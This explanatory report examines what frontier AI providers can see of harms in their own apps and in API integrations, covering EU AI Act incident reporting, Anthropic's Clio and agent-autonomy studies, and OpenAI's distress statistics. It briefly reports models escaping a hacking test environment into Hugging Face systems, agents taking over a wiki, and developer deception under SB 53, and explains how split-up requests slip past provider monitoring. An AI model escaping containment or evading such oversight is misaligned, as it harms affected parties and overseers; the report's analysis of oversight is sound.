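# What frontier AI providers can observe in their own products and in products built on their APIs

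## How a frontier model reaches its users, and what counts as an incident

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks with software tools. A handful of companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies run their own products on the models, such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, and also sell access to other companies, which build the models into shopping sites, office software and coding tools. EU law requires developers of the most advanced models to track and report serious harms that result from their models. A developer can report only the harms it learns about, and that depends heavily on whether the injured person was using the developer's own product or another company's.

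A model's provider is the company that develops it and places it on the market. An integrator builds its own product on another company's model, and the end user is the person who uses the finished product. The integrator's software sends requests to the model and receives its outputs through the provider's API (application programming interface). Anthropic describes API customers as reaching its Claude models "programmatically", whereas users of its chat site type into a web page.

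An invented example shows the difference. A woman cleaning limescale from her toilet asks the provider's chat app whether she can pour in an acidic descaler after bleach, and the model wrongly tells her she can. The mixture gives off chlorine gas and she ends up in hospital. Now suppose she instead asks the customer-service bot of the shop that sold her the descaler, and the bot runs on the same model. She gets the same wrong answer and suffers the same injury.

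In the chat app, she has an account with the provider, the provider's servers hold her conversation, and she would probably take any complaint to the provider. On the shop's website, she may not know which model she is talking to, or that an outside company is involved. The shop knows who she is, perhaps by an order number, and receives any complaint she makes. Its software adds instructions and product information to her question and sends everything to the provider under the shop's own API account, so the provider exchanges text with the shop rather than directly with her.

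Bots of this kind are common. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), a study of how people and companies use Claude, found that customer-service work, such as automated help with payments and billing, is prevalent in the API data.

The EU AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has its own terms for these roles, which only partly match everyday usage. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in its online edition of the Act, defines a "downstream provider" as anyone who provides an AI system with a model built in. That includes the shop, but also a model developer that builds its own model into its own app. In this report, "integrator" means only a company working with someone else's model. The Act's "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. If the shop bought its bot ready-made from a software firm,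 the firm is the integrator and the shop is a deployer, which puts one more company between the woman and the provider.

### The channels

The simplest channels are a provider's own chat app and a direct API connection. Three other channels involve another company. In cloud resale, a cloud company such as Amazon or Google offers the model on its own platform and bills the customer itself. A gateway, such as OpenRouter, accepts requests in a common format and forwards them to many providers' models. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs it as an agent. Some harnesses, such as the coding tool Cursor, are made by companies other than the model's provider. The table shows the usual arrangement for each channel, but individual contracts vary.

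| Channel | Who holds the end user's account | Who holds the conversation | Who hears complaints first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own chat app | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Provider's own agent | Provider | Provider, for the text that passes through the model; the user's machine holds the files it changed | Provider |
| Direct API | Integrator; the provider has only the integrator's account | Integrator; the provider receives separate requests | Integrator |
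| Cloud resale | Integrator, which is in turn the cloud company's customer | Integrator; requests go to the cloud company's platform | Integrator, then the cloud company |
| Gateway | Integrator, which is in turn the gateway's customer | Integrator; requests pass through the gateway | Integrator, then the gateway |
| Another maker's harness | Harness maker, unless users plug in their own API keys | Harness maker or the user's machine | Harness maker |

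The first two rows are first-party products, which the model's provider runs itself. The other rows cover third-party integrations, though a developer can also call the API directly for private use, with no product or end user.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) defines "first-party API", or "1P API", traffic as API traffic "routed directly through Anthropic". According to the trade news site PPC Land, this excludes Claude on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud Vertex, the two cloud companies' platforms. If the shop's bot called Anthropic directly, its traffic would count as first-party API traffic, even though the bot would still be a third-party integration. The January edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) also calls this traffic "enterprise data" because most of it comes from businesses.

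The contents of the category have also changed. In the March edition, Anthropic explained that Claude Code, its own coding agent, had grown into a large share of the first-party API traffic it sampled, so the sample mixed a first-party product with other companies' bots. Claude Code also splits one piece of work into many small API calls, which the analysis labelled as distinct tasks, so one user's afternoon of programming could appear as many tasks. The June edition treats chat, the office agent Cowork, Claude Code and the first-party API as separate surfaces. Comparing channels over time therefore requires checking which edition each figure comes from. The samples also don't show how large the channels are, since for the January edition Anthropic drew one million conversations from its chat site and one million transcripts from the API, regardless of the true volumes.

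### What the AI Act counts as a serious incident

The reporting duty applies only to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The European Commission's text defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into a variety of downstream systems. A systemic risk is one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain". Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training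 took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A model with these capabilities is a systemic-risk model, and Article 55 places extra duties on its provider.

Because of the wording about the value chain, harm that spreads through integrators' products is part of what makes a risk systemic. A provider that monitored only its own apps would therefore see only part of what the law covers.

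A serious incident, in point 49 of the same definitions, is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

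The woman's poisoning would qualify as a serious incident if the harm to her health was serious. She mixed the chemicals herself, but the definition includes harm caused "indirectly". If she had doubted the answer and put the bottle away, there would have been no serious incident, however dangerous the advice.

Other parts of the incident record use different definitions, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several of them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from anyone, accepts alleged "near harm" as well as harm. Under California's SB 53, a state law on frontier models, a "critical safety incident" can include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. The same event can therefore count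 as an incident under one definition but not another. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook whose monitoring and reporting measures help providers show that they comply with the EU AI Act, goes further than the Act on near misses. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) identifies three places where the Code includes them, while the Act never uses the term.

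The Act's definition also doesn't match its reporting duty, because the definition concerns an AI *system*, such as a chat app or a shop's bot, while the duty falls on the provider of a *model*. Article 55(1)(c), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires that provider to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

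The mismatch doesn't matter for the chat app, because one company provides both the system and the model. The shop's bot is a system that belongs to the shop or its software supplier, but the duty falls on the model's provider, which has never dealt with the woman. *Recital 115*, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, resolves most of this problem. It ties the duty to cases where "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", with no exception for use inside another company's product. But recitals only guide how a law is read and are not binding on their own, and "causes" is narrower than "directly or indirectly leads to". If the shop had given the model a faulty product sheet, the provider could argue that the sheet caused the injury.

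The shop may not have to report the incident under the Act, because Article 73 requires reports from providers of high-risk AI systems, and a retailer's customer-service bot would not normally count as high-risk. The duty to report can therefore fall on the company that knows least about what happened.

Official guidance on the definition mainly covers the other regime. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), deals with Article 73 and expressly excludes the Article 55 duty. The Commission did publish a reporting template for model providers on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The AI Office could not enforce the Article 55 duty until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August,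 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Three events in 2026, all involving OpenAI, show that the reporting threshold is still unsettled. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the European regulators, and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The incident came through none of the channels in the table because the models were still being tested inside the company, but the recital's mention of "development" brings such cases into scope. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis, who writes for a firm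 that sells compliance training, doubts that this meets the definition, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and filling a wiki with agents' messages is hard to call serious harm to property. The Commission confirmed the filing but did not name the provision it was made under. OpenAI filed no formal report on the third event, the "RubyGems" security incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed for Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be. Because the threshold is so loose, the number of reports the AI Office receives depends partly on how cautious each company's lawyers are.

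### From harm to record

For a harm to enter the incident record under the right model's name, five things have to happen.

1. A trace exists: a log, a saved chat or a screenshot preserves what the model produced.
2. Someone notices the trace, or an automated filter flags it.
3. Someone ties it to harm in the world.
4. Someone ties it to the model.
5. Someone reports it to a regulator or a public database, or publishes it where a database will pick it up.

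They need not come in this order. Often the injury comes first and a doctor, relative or lawyer goes looking for the trace afterwards.

In the chat app case, the provider has the woman's conversation on its servers for as long as its retention terms allow. Its filters may well miss the exchange, because both the question about cleaning a toilet and the friendly answer look harmless. The log doesn't record the gas or the ambulance, so the provider has to learn of the harm from someone else, most likely the woman or her family. Tracing the harm to the model is then fairly easy, because the product's name was on her screen and the provider can look up which version answered. The provider also has the legal duty to report.

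Each of these is harder with the shop's bot. The shop may not have kept the full chat. If she complains, a service agent may refund the descaler and close the ticket. Even if the shop realizes that its bot's advice injured someone, it still has to find out which model gave the advice, and its software supplier may have changed models since. Someone then has to notify the provider, which otherwise cannot distinguish this request from the thousands of other cleaning questions retailers send it.

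Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident are scattered among partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, and that no single actor can see them all. Automated monitoring only partly makes up for this. They cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which engineers build alarms to detect. An injury at home triggers no alarm at the provider, so people probably have to report a larger share of such harms.

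One of the open questions Sidhu and colleagues list is how to count harm that one model causes across many people or many separate deployments. Suppose forty people receive the same bad advice about bleach. If all forty used the chat app, their complaints go to one company, which can spot the pattern and file a single report. If they used the bots of forty different shops, each shop receives one odd complaint and has no reason to think there are others.

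## What providers see in their own chat apps and agents

If a provider's chat app gives forty people the same bad advice about bleach, the provider can search its records for the other thirty-nine as soon as one of them complains. Until then, it has to spot the harm in those records, which mostly show what people typed and when.

### Accounts and ages

An account shows the provider which conversations belong to the same customer. Signing up usually takes an email address and a stated age, and a paid plan adds billing details. This information doesn't reveal harm by itself, but it helps the provider link related conversations and accounts. Support staff can find the bleach conversation when the woman's sister writes in, and investigators can use a shared payment card to trace one abusive account to several more.

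Providers also infer things that users don't tell them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) breaks down use of ChatGPT's consumer plans by estimated age, gender and location, using typically feminine names as a clue to gender. Providers could use such estimates to check whether harmful answers reach one age group or country more often than others.

Age matters most for safety, because an answer that is fine for an adult may be dangerous for a thirteen-year-old. OpenAI's policy is to give users the under-18 version of ChatGPT whenever it is unsure of their age (*Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI*, 2025). Its age-prediction model uses the stated age, the age of the account, the hours of activity, patterns of use and conversation topics, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026). Testers at the institute, which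 is part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, registered accounts as adults, used them over many days and told ChatGPT that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this, and OpenAI had the stated age on its servers, but none of the accounts ever switched to the teen version.

People can also have more than one account. A teenager whose parents monitor one account can open another that has no history and isn't linked to a parent. Unless the provider connects the two accounts, it counts one person as two users and sees only part of that person's conversations in each account.

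### Conversation history

OpenAI has observed that a message can look harmless alone but worrying as part of a pattern, within a long conversation or across several. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), it announced changes meant to catch such cases. In the bleach case, suppose the woman asks about descaler at ten o'clock and at half past ten, in a new chat, asks why her chest burns. Neither question is alarming by itself, but together they come close to evidence of an injury, and the provider can connect them because both came from her account.

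Linked sessions also let providers measure how long people use a product. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and under 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). To calculate either figure, OpenAI needed timestamps tied to individual users. The average is reassuring about most teenagers but is little help in assessing the small group with very long sessions, where worries about dependence are greatest.

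How well OpenAI's systems use this history is in dispute. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can receive alerts in a few high-risk situations, and in August 2026 OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts without triggering an alert. Only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics triggered alerts. The institute concluded that the system probably responds more to accumulated history than to the seriousness of a message.

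OpenAI replied that linking the accounts and switching on the alerts can take hours, so most of the tests may have ended before the feature was working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked long enough and still produced no prompt alert. OpenAI's explanation can't account for those, but they are a subset of a small sample. Repeating the test on accounts linked several days earlier would give better evidence than the exchange has so far. If the institute is right, the alerts would miss a teenager in crisis who has just started using the app.

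### Ratings, flags and human readers

Chat apps usually let users rate an answer with a thumbs up or down. Each rating is tied to a particular answer, but it measures satisfaction at the time. The woman might have given the bleach answer a thumbs up before she opened the bottle, and someone annoyed by a sensible refusal might give it a thumbs down. A complaint comes later and is the only routine signal likely to describe the injury, provided that somebody connects the injury with the chat and reports it.

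Providers look for harmful content without waiting for complaints. They use classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as self-harm or fraud. OpenAI runs them on text, images and audio in real time, and also compares uploads with lists of known child abuse material. A flag means that the content resembles something the provider looks for. There may have been no harm, and the model may have refused the request.

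People then read some of the flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such process. An adult user can name a friend or relative for OpenAI to notify in a crisis. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. A small team of trained reviewers then assesses the situation and decides whether to send the notification, which leaves out all details of the chat. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour. The reviewers judge from the conversation, without a doctor or relative to consult, and OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not reflect exactly what the person is going through.

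Review also depends on staff numbers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with disturbing content among millions of messages. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked documents to show that people were also reading ChatGPT prompts, some with sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. These readers may come across signs of harm, but finding them is not the purpose of their work.

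Privacy rules limit which conversations staff may read. At Anthropic, a small number of designated staff may read conversations flagged as breaking its usage policy (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024, *Clio*). Asking how to clean a toilet doesn't break the policy, so those staff would probably never see the bleach conversation.

### How Clio finds patterns without reading every chat

Clio, the subject of that paper, is Anthropic's tool for studying large numbers of conversations at once. The company renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), its plain-language account of the system. It works in stages:

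1. For each conversation, Clio records certain attributes. It counts some directly, such as the number of turns, and has a Claude model write others, such as a short statement of the topic that leaves out private details.
2. It converts each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into clusters.
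3. Claude reads a sample from each cluster and gives the cluster a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. Clio groups the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start from "writing assistance" and work down to narrower topics.

In ordinary research, Clio applies two more safeguards before an analyst sees anything. It drops clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information. The analyst sees only titles, summaries and totals, not the chats. When Tamkin and colleagues audited the output from 5,000 conversations, they found no cluster with private data. They also tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew, and it sorted them into the right categories 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so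 a provider can afford to repeat the analysis often.

For safety work, Anthropic turns off both the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a result back to individual accounts. This is necessary because the minimum size would hide a cluster of three accounts planning a fraud.

Three of the paper's cases involve groups of accounts. In the first, Clio found a large cluster of chats in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed them. In the second, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In the third, heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude. In several of these attempts, the wording varied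 enough to get past a simple text search, but Clio groups conversations by meaning.

Anthropic also used Clio when it didn't know what to look for. After it released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer desktop, it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude did so. Before the 2024 US elections, staff reviewed clusters of political conversations. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaign work that Anthropic's policy forbids, such as writing campaign material.

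The researchers then compared Clio with Anthropic's existing classifiers. A Claude model scored each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and a cluster's average score broadly tracked the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a sword does. The researchers treated the model's score as the correct answer, so the comparison would not reveal errors that the model and the classifiers share.

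This is good evidence that a provider can find organised misuse in its own app. It is weaker evidence that it can find accidental injuries, because every case in which Anthropic took action involved people breaking its rules, usually in bulk. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single extreme case, cannot prove a pattern is absent, and does not show what people do after a conversation. Forty conversations about bleach among millions would probably be grouped into a large cluster about household cleaning and go unnoticed.

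### Counting users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI used its access to whole conversations to estimate how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains these figures:

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
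| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI produced these figures by writing detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, checking the definitions with outside clinicians and searching its traffic for matches. Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. OpenAI called the figures initial estimates that might change materially as its methods improved.

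These small shares represent large numbers of people. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. It gave no new estimates of distress, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any since. If the October shares still held in February, about 630,000 people a week were showing possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million were showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

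Signs this rare are hard to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test that catches 99% of sick people and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy ones would find 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it would also flag about 1,000 who are healthy. Counting every positive result as a case would overstate the disease about elevenfold. OpenAI did not give its own error rates in the post, so readers cannot tell how much such errors affect the table.

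The two columns also measure different things, and only the first, the share of users, indicates how many people may be in trouble. Suppose 1,000 users send 100 messages each in a week, and 50 of those 100,000 messages suggest suicidal thoughts. The share of messages is 0.05% regardless of who wrote them. If 50 different people wrote them, 5% of users are affected, but if one person wrote all 50, only 0.1% are. To distinguish these cases, a provider needs to know which messages came from the same user. If it receives only separate requests, it can calculate the share of messages but not the share of users.

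Dividing the message share by the user share gives the average number of flagged messages per flagged user, as a fraction of all the messages an average user sends in a week. For psychosis and mania the result is about one seventh, so a flagged user sends, on average, about one flagged message for every seven messages of any kind that an average user sends. Because OpenAI rounded its figures, the true fraction could be anywhere from about a fifteenth to a quarter. This calculation doesn't work for suicide because the two columns use different definitions.

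None of these figures measures harm done by ChatGPT. Many people with these symptoms would have had them anyway, and some may have received good advice. OpenAI also assessed the model's answers, and estimated that an updated model had cut the share falling short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It did not say what the share had been before the update, so the number of bad answers remains unknown. The answers are also hard to judge, and clinicians who assessed the same responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

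### What agent sessions add

Unlike most chat records, an agent's records include some of the results of the model's actions. When Claude Code runs a command on a user's computer, the model receives the output as text, such as a passing test result or an error message. If the agent deletes the wrong database, the session may contain the command, the error that followed and the user's angry reply.

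Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how much a provider can learn from such records. The study covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and work. Claude took an average of about ten actions per instruction, and sometimes more than 100. A model classified the work in each transcript, and the researchers checked its labels against automatic logs of code changes. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as writing or changing code.

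The researchers also had the model rate each user's expertise in the task and judge whether the session succeeded. Their strictest measure, "verified success", required hard evidence such as passing tests or saved code changes. Novices reached it in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When the transcript showed signs of trouble, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

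The study is about productivity, but a provider could use the same method to look for harm. It could search for sessions in which an agent deleted files and the user then objected, and check whether this happened more often to novices or after a new model came out. Because the sessions are linked to people, it could also tell whether a hundred such sessions came from a hundred users or from one with a badly configured computer.

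Approvals and interruptions would help show how an accident happened. Coding agents commonly ask for permission before risky actions, though users can let them proceed automatically, and an earlier Anthropic report tracked how often they do so. A user who approved deleting a database may have been misled by the agent's description, or may have clicked without reading it. If the user stopped the agent halfway, the record shows roughly when they noticed a problem. Neither signal is conclusive. For example, people also interrupt an agent because they have changed their minds.

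The records still depend on what users choose to write. Managers had slightly higher rates of verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests this may be partly because managers are more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted. Reports of damage could be skewed in the same way, since one user may complain angrily while another just closes the window.

The study also left out non-interactive use, in which Claude Code runs without a person giving instructions along the way. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity, and nobody is present to object during it. Even for the sessions it studied, Anthropic could not see whether people later used the code or threw it away. A session that produced a faulty billing script would still look successful if the script started overcharging customers three weeks later.

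## What providers see in API traffic from other companies' products

When the shop's bot sends the woman's question to the provider, the API request may include far more text than she typed. But it contains very little information about her, and none about what she does after reading the answer.

### What is in a request

Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for the company's main API call, lists what a request and its response can contain. For the shop's bot, the main parts might look like this:

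| Part | Contents for the shop's bot | What the provider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| API key | The key of the shop or its software supplier | Which company is its customer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions and product information | What the product is for, and what the model was working from |
| Messages | The woman's question and the chat so far | What she wants, usually in her own words |
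| Tool definitions | Descriptions of functions such as "look up order" | What the model can ask the shop's software to do |
| Tool results | The order details that the software found | What happened when the software ran a tool |
| User ID (optional) | A code for the woman's shop account | Which requests concern the same person |
| Output | An answer, or a call to a tool | What the model wrote or tried to do |

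The system prompt can be valuable evidence. If it includes a shop's product sheet with the false claim that a descaler is safe to use after bleach, an investigator at the provider can find the sheet in the request and see where the mistake came from.

To look up the order, the model writes a call that names the tool and gives the order number. The shop's software runs the look-up and can then send the result back in a new request, a step Anthropic's reference describes as optional. If the model's last output is a call to a refund tool, the provider may have a record of the call but never learn whether the shop paid the refund. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the provider's side, in which case the provider also has the result.

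Anthropic's *Messages examples* also describes the API as "stateless", which means that by default the server doesn't remember earlier turns. The software therefore sends the whole conversation each time. If the woman has exchanged six messages with the bot, the latest request contains all of them, so the provider can see an ordinary chat up to that point without having to link separate requests. If she comes back the next day, though, the shop's software will probably start a new history, and nothing in the text will connect it with the old one.

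The conversation history in a request doesn't prove what Claude said earlier, because the developer's software can write the earlier "answers" itself. Developers do this for innocent reasons, such as showing the model the style they want. If a request shows Claude recommending bleach two turns ago, Anthropic would need its own copy of that output to be sure Claude wrote it. Software can also replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary, which may leave out the name of the cleaning product. Anthropic's newest models limit some kinds of editing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if software changes an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that Claude produced later in the conversation.

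### What a request leaves out

The API key identifies a company, and thousands of people may be using that company's product. The provider can't tell these users apart unless the company's software adds a user ID or a user types identifying details, such as a name or order number.

The provider also doesn't know what appeared on her screen. The shop may filter the model's answer, shorten it or add a safety warning underneath. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, its advice to developers, suggests that it can be safer to match a customer's question to an existing support article than to have the model write a new answer. If the shop does this, the model's output may be only an article number. The dangerous sentence would then be in an article the provider has never received, and searching the provider's records for bad advice about bleach would not find it.

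Providers also can't see the human reviews and user complaints that integrators handle themselves. OpenAI sensibly recommends that integrators have people review outputs before anyone uses them in practice, give users an easy way to report problems, and have someone read the reports. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* similarly asks developers to send users' reports of harmful content to a monitored queue.

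The provider can learn what happened afterwards only from later requests. If the woman returns to the same chat and types that her throat is burning, the provider receives that message. If she calls an ambulance instead, the conversation ends just as it would if she had been satisfied with the answer.

### Anthropic's study of agents

Anthropic ran into these limits when it studied how much freedom people give AI agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In Claude Code, Anthropic could link requests and follow a piece of work from start to finish. For other companies' agents, it could not reliably tell which API requests belonged to the same session, so it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API and had Claude assess each one separately,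 along with the system prompt and conversation history in that request.

Anthropic used the Claude Code data to measure how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models were the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the tool more and given it more ambitious work.

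Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had completed about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to newcomers checking each action beforehand and experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

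Claude also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

To calculate most of these figures, the researchers had to know where a turn began and ended, or how many sessions a user had already completed. They had neither for other companies' agents. What they could do was have Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10, once for risk and once for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could do substantial harm. They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores:

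| Group of tool calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium metal and reactive chemicals in laboratories | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Most groups scored low for risk. Of the tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones.

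Claude inferred all of this from the text of the requests, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They checked the method against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. For instance, a request may include a user's message only because the software is submitting it for moderation. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But an integrator's staff may check an agent's work later, outside the request, so some agents that looked unsupervised probably had human oversight. The first error overstates human involvement and the second understates it, and the data don't show which is larger.

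The risk scores have a similar problem. Anthropic could not tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests, so the groups that look most dangerous may consist largely of exercises. But the analysis also dropped any group with too few distinct tool calls or customers, so a dangerous task that only one company performs would not appear.

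Sampling by tool call also gives long tasks extra weight. A coding job with 200 calls counts a hundred times as much as a job with two, such as a shop's bot looking up an order and sending an email. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, but it may account for a much smaller share of tasks or companies. The bot's email can't be undone, so irreversible actions may also look rarer in a sample of calls than they would in a sample of tasks.

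Without sessions, nobody can correct for this. If every task takes 100 calls and 0.8% of calls are irreversible, the share of tasks containing an irreversible call could be anywhere from 0.8%, if those calls are packed into as few tasks as possible, to 80%, if they are spread as widely as possible. Both extremes are consistent with the published figure, and the hundredfold difference between them matters to anyone estimating how many tasks could go badly wrong.

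The study is still the most detailed public account of what a provider can learn about other companies' agents, though it covers only one provider in late 2025 and early 2026. It supports the claim that most individual actions were minor, but not any claim about how often whole tasks ended in harm. Anthropic again used Claude Code for its later study of whether agents' work succeeded.

### Ten harmless requests

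Information can go missing between requests. In an invented case, a small electricity supplier uses an agent bought from a software company to deal with unpaid bills. Long histories are expensive to send, so the software starts each step afresh and passes on only a short result. One customer who has fallen behind has written that his wife depends on a breathing machine at home.

| Request | What the model does |
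|---|---|
| 1 | Sorts the day's letters, and files the man's under "asks for more time to pay" |
| 2 | Shortens that letter to "family illness, wants extension" |
| 3 | Matches the man's name to account 4471 |
| 4 | Lists the accounts more than 90 days overdue, including 4471 |
| 5 | Removes customers who have a payment plan, which leaves 4471 on the list |
| 6 | Drafts a polite final reminder |
| 7 | Checks which customers have missed the deadline in the reminder |
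| 8 | Checks the register of medically vulnerable customers, to which nobody has added 4471 |
| 9 | Finds the meter number for each remaining account |
| 10 | Calls the tool that switches those meters off |

Each request looks like ordinary work for an electricity company. A risk classifier might score the tenth higher, but it would do the same for every lawful disconnection. Anyone who read all ten in order would see the danger. But to find those ten among everything else the software company sends under the same key, the provider would have to connect a name in one request with an account number in another and a meter number in a third.

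The model lacks the same information. By the tenth request it has only a list of meter numbers, which don't indicate a problem. If the software had sent the full history each time, the request that cut off the power would have included the letter about the breathing machine, and both the model and the provider's filters could have detected the risk. The way the integrator's software divides the work causes this problem. Software that hands parts of a job to several agents can have the same effect, and someone planning a fraud could split up the work on purpose.

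If the supplier had used the provider's own agent, the provider could have linked the steps. Anthropic has begun to offer features that would make requests from other companies' products easier to link. One is message threads, which it launched as a trial feature on 2 November 2026. The server keeps the conversation and the software sends only what is new, so the requests are connected from the start. Anthropic presents threads as a way to make long conversations faster, and it deletes each one within an hour of its last use. Threads wouldn't help with the electricity supplier, because its software would open a new one for every step. Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents for integrators, goes further by grouping an agent's work into sessions.

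### Safety identifiers

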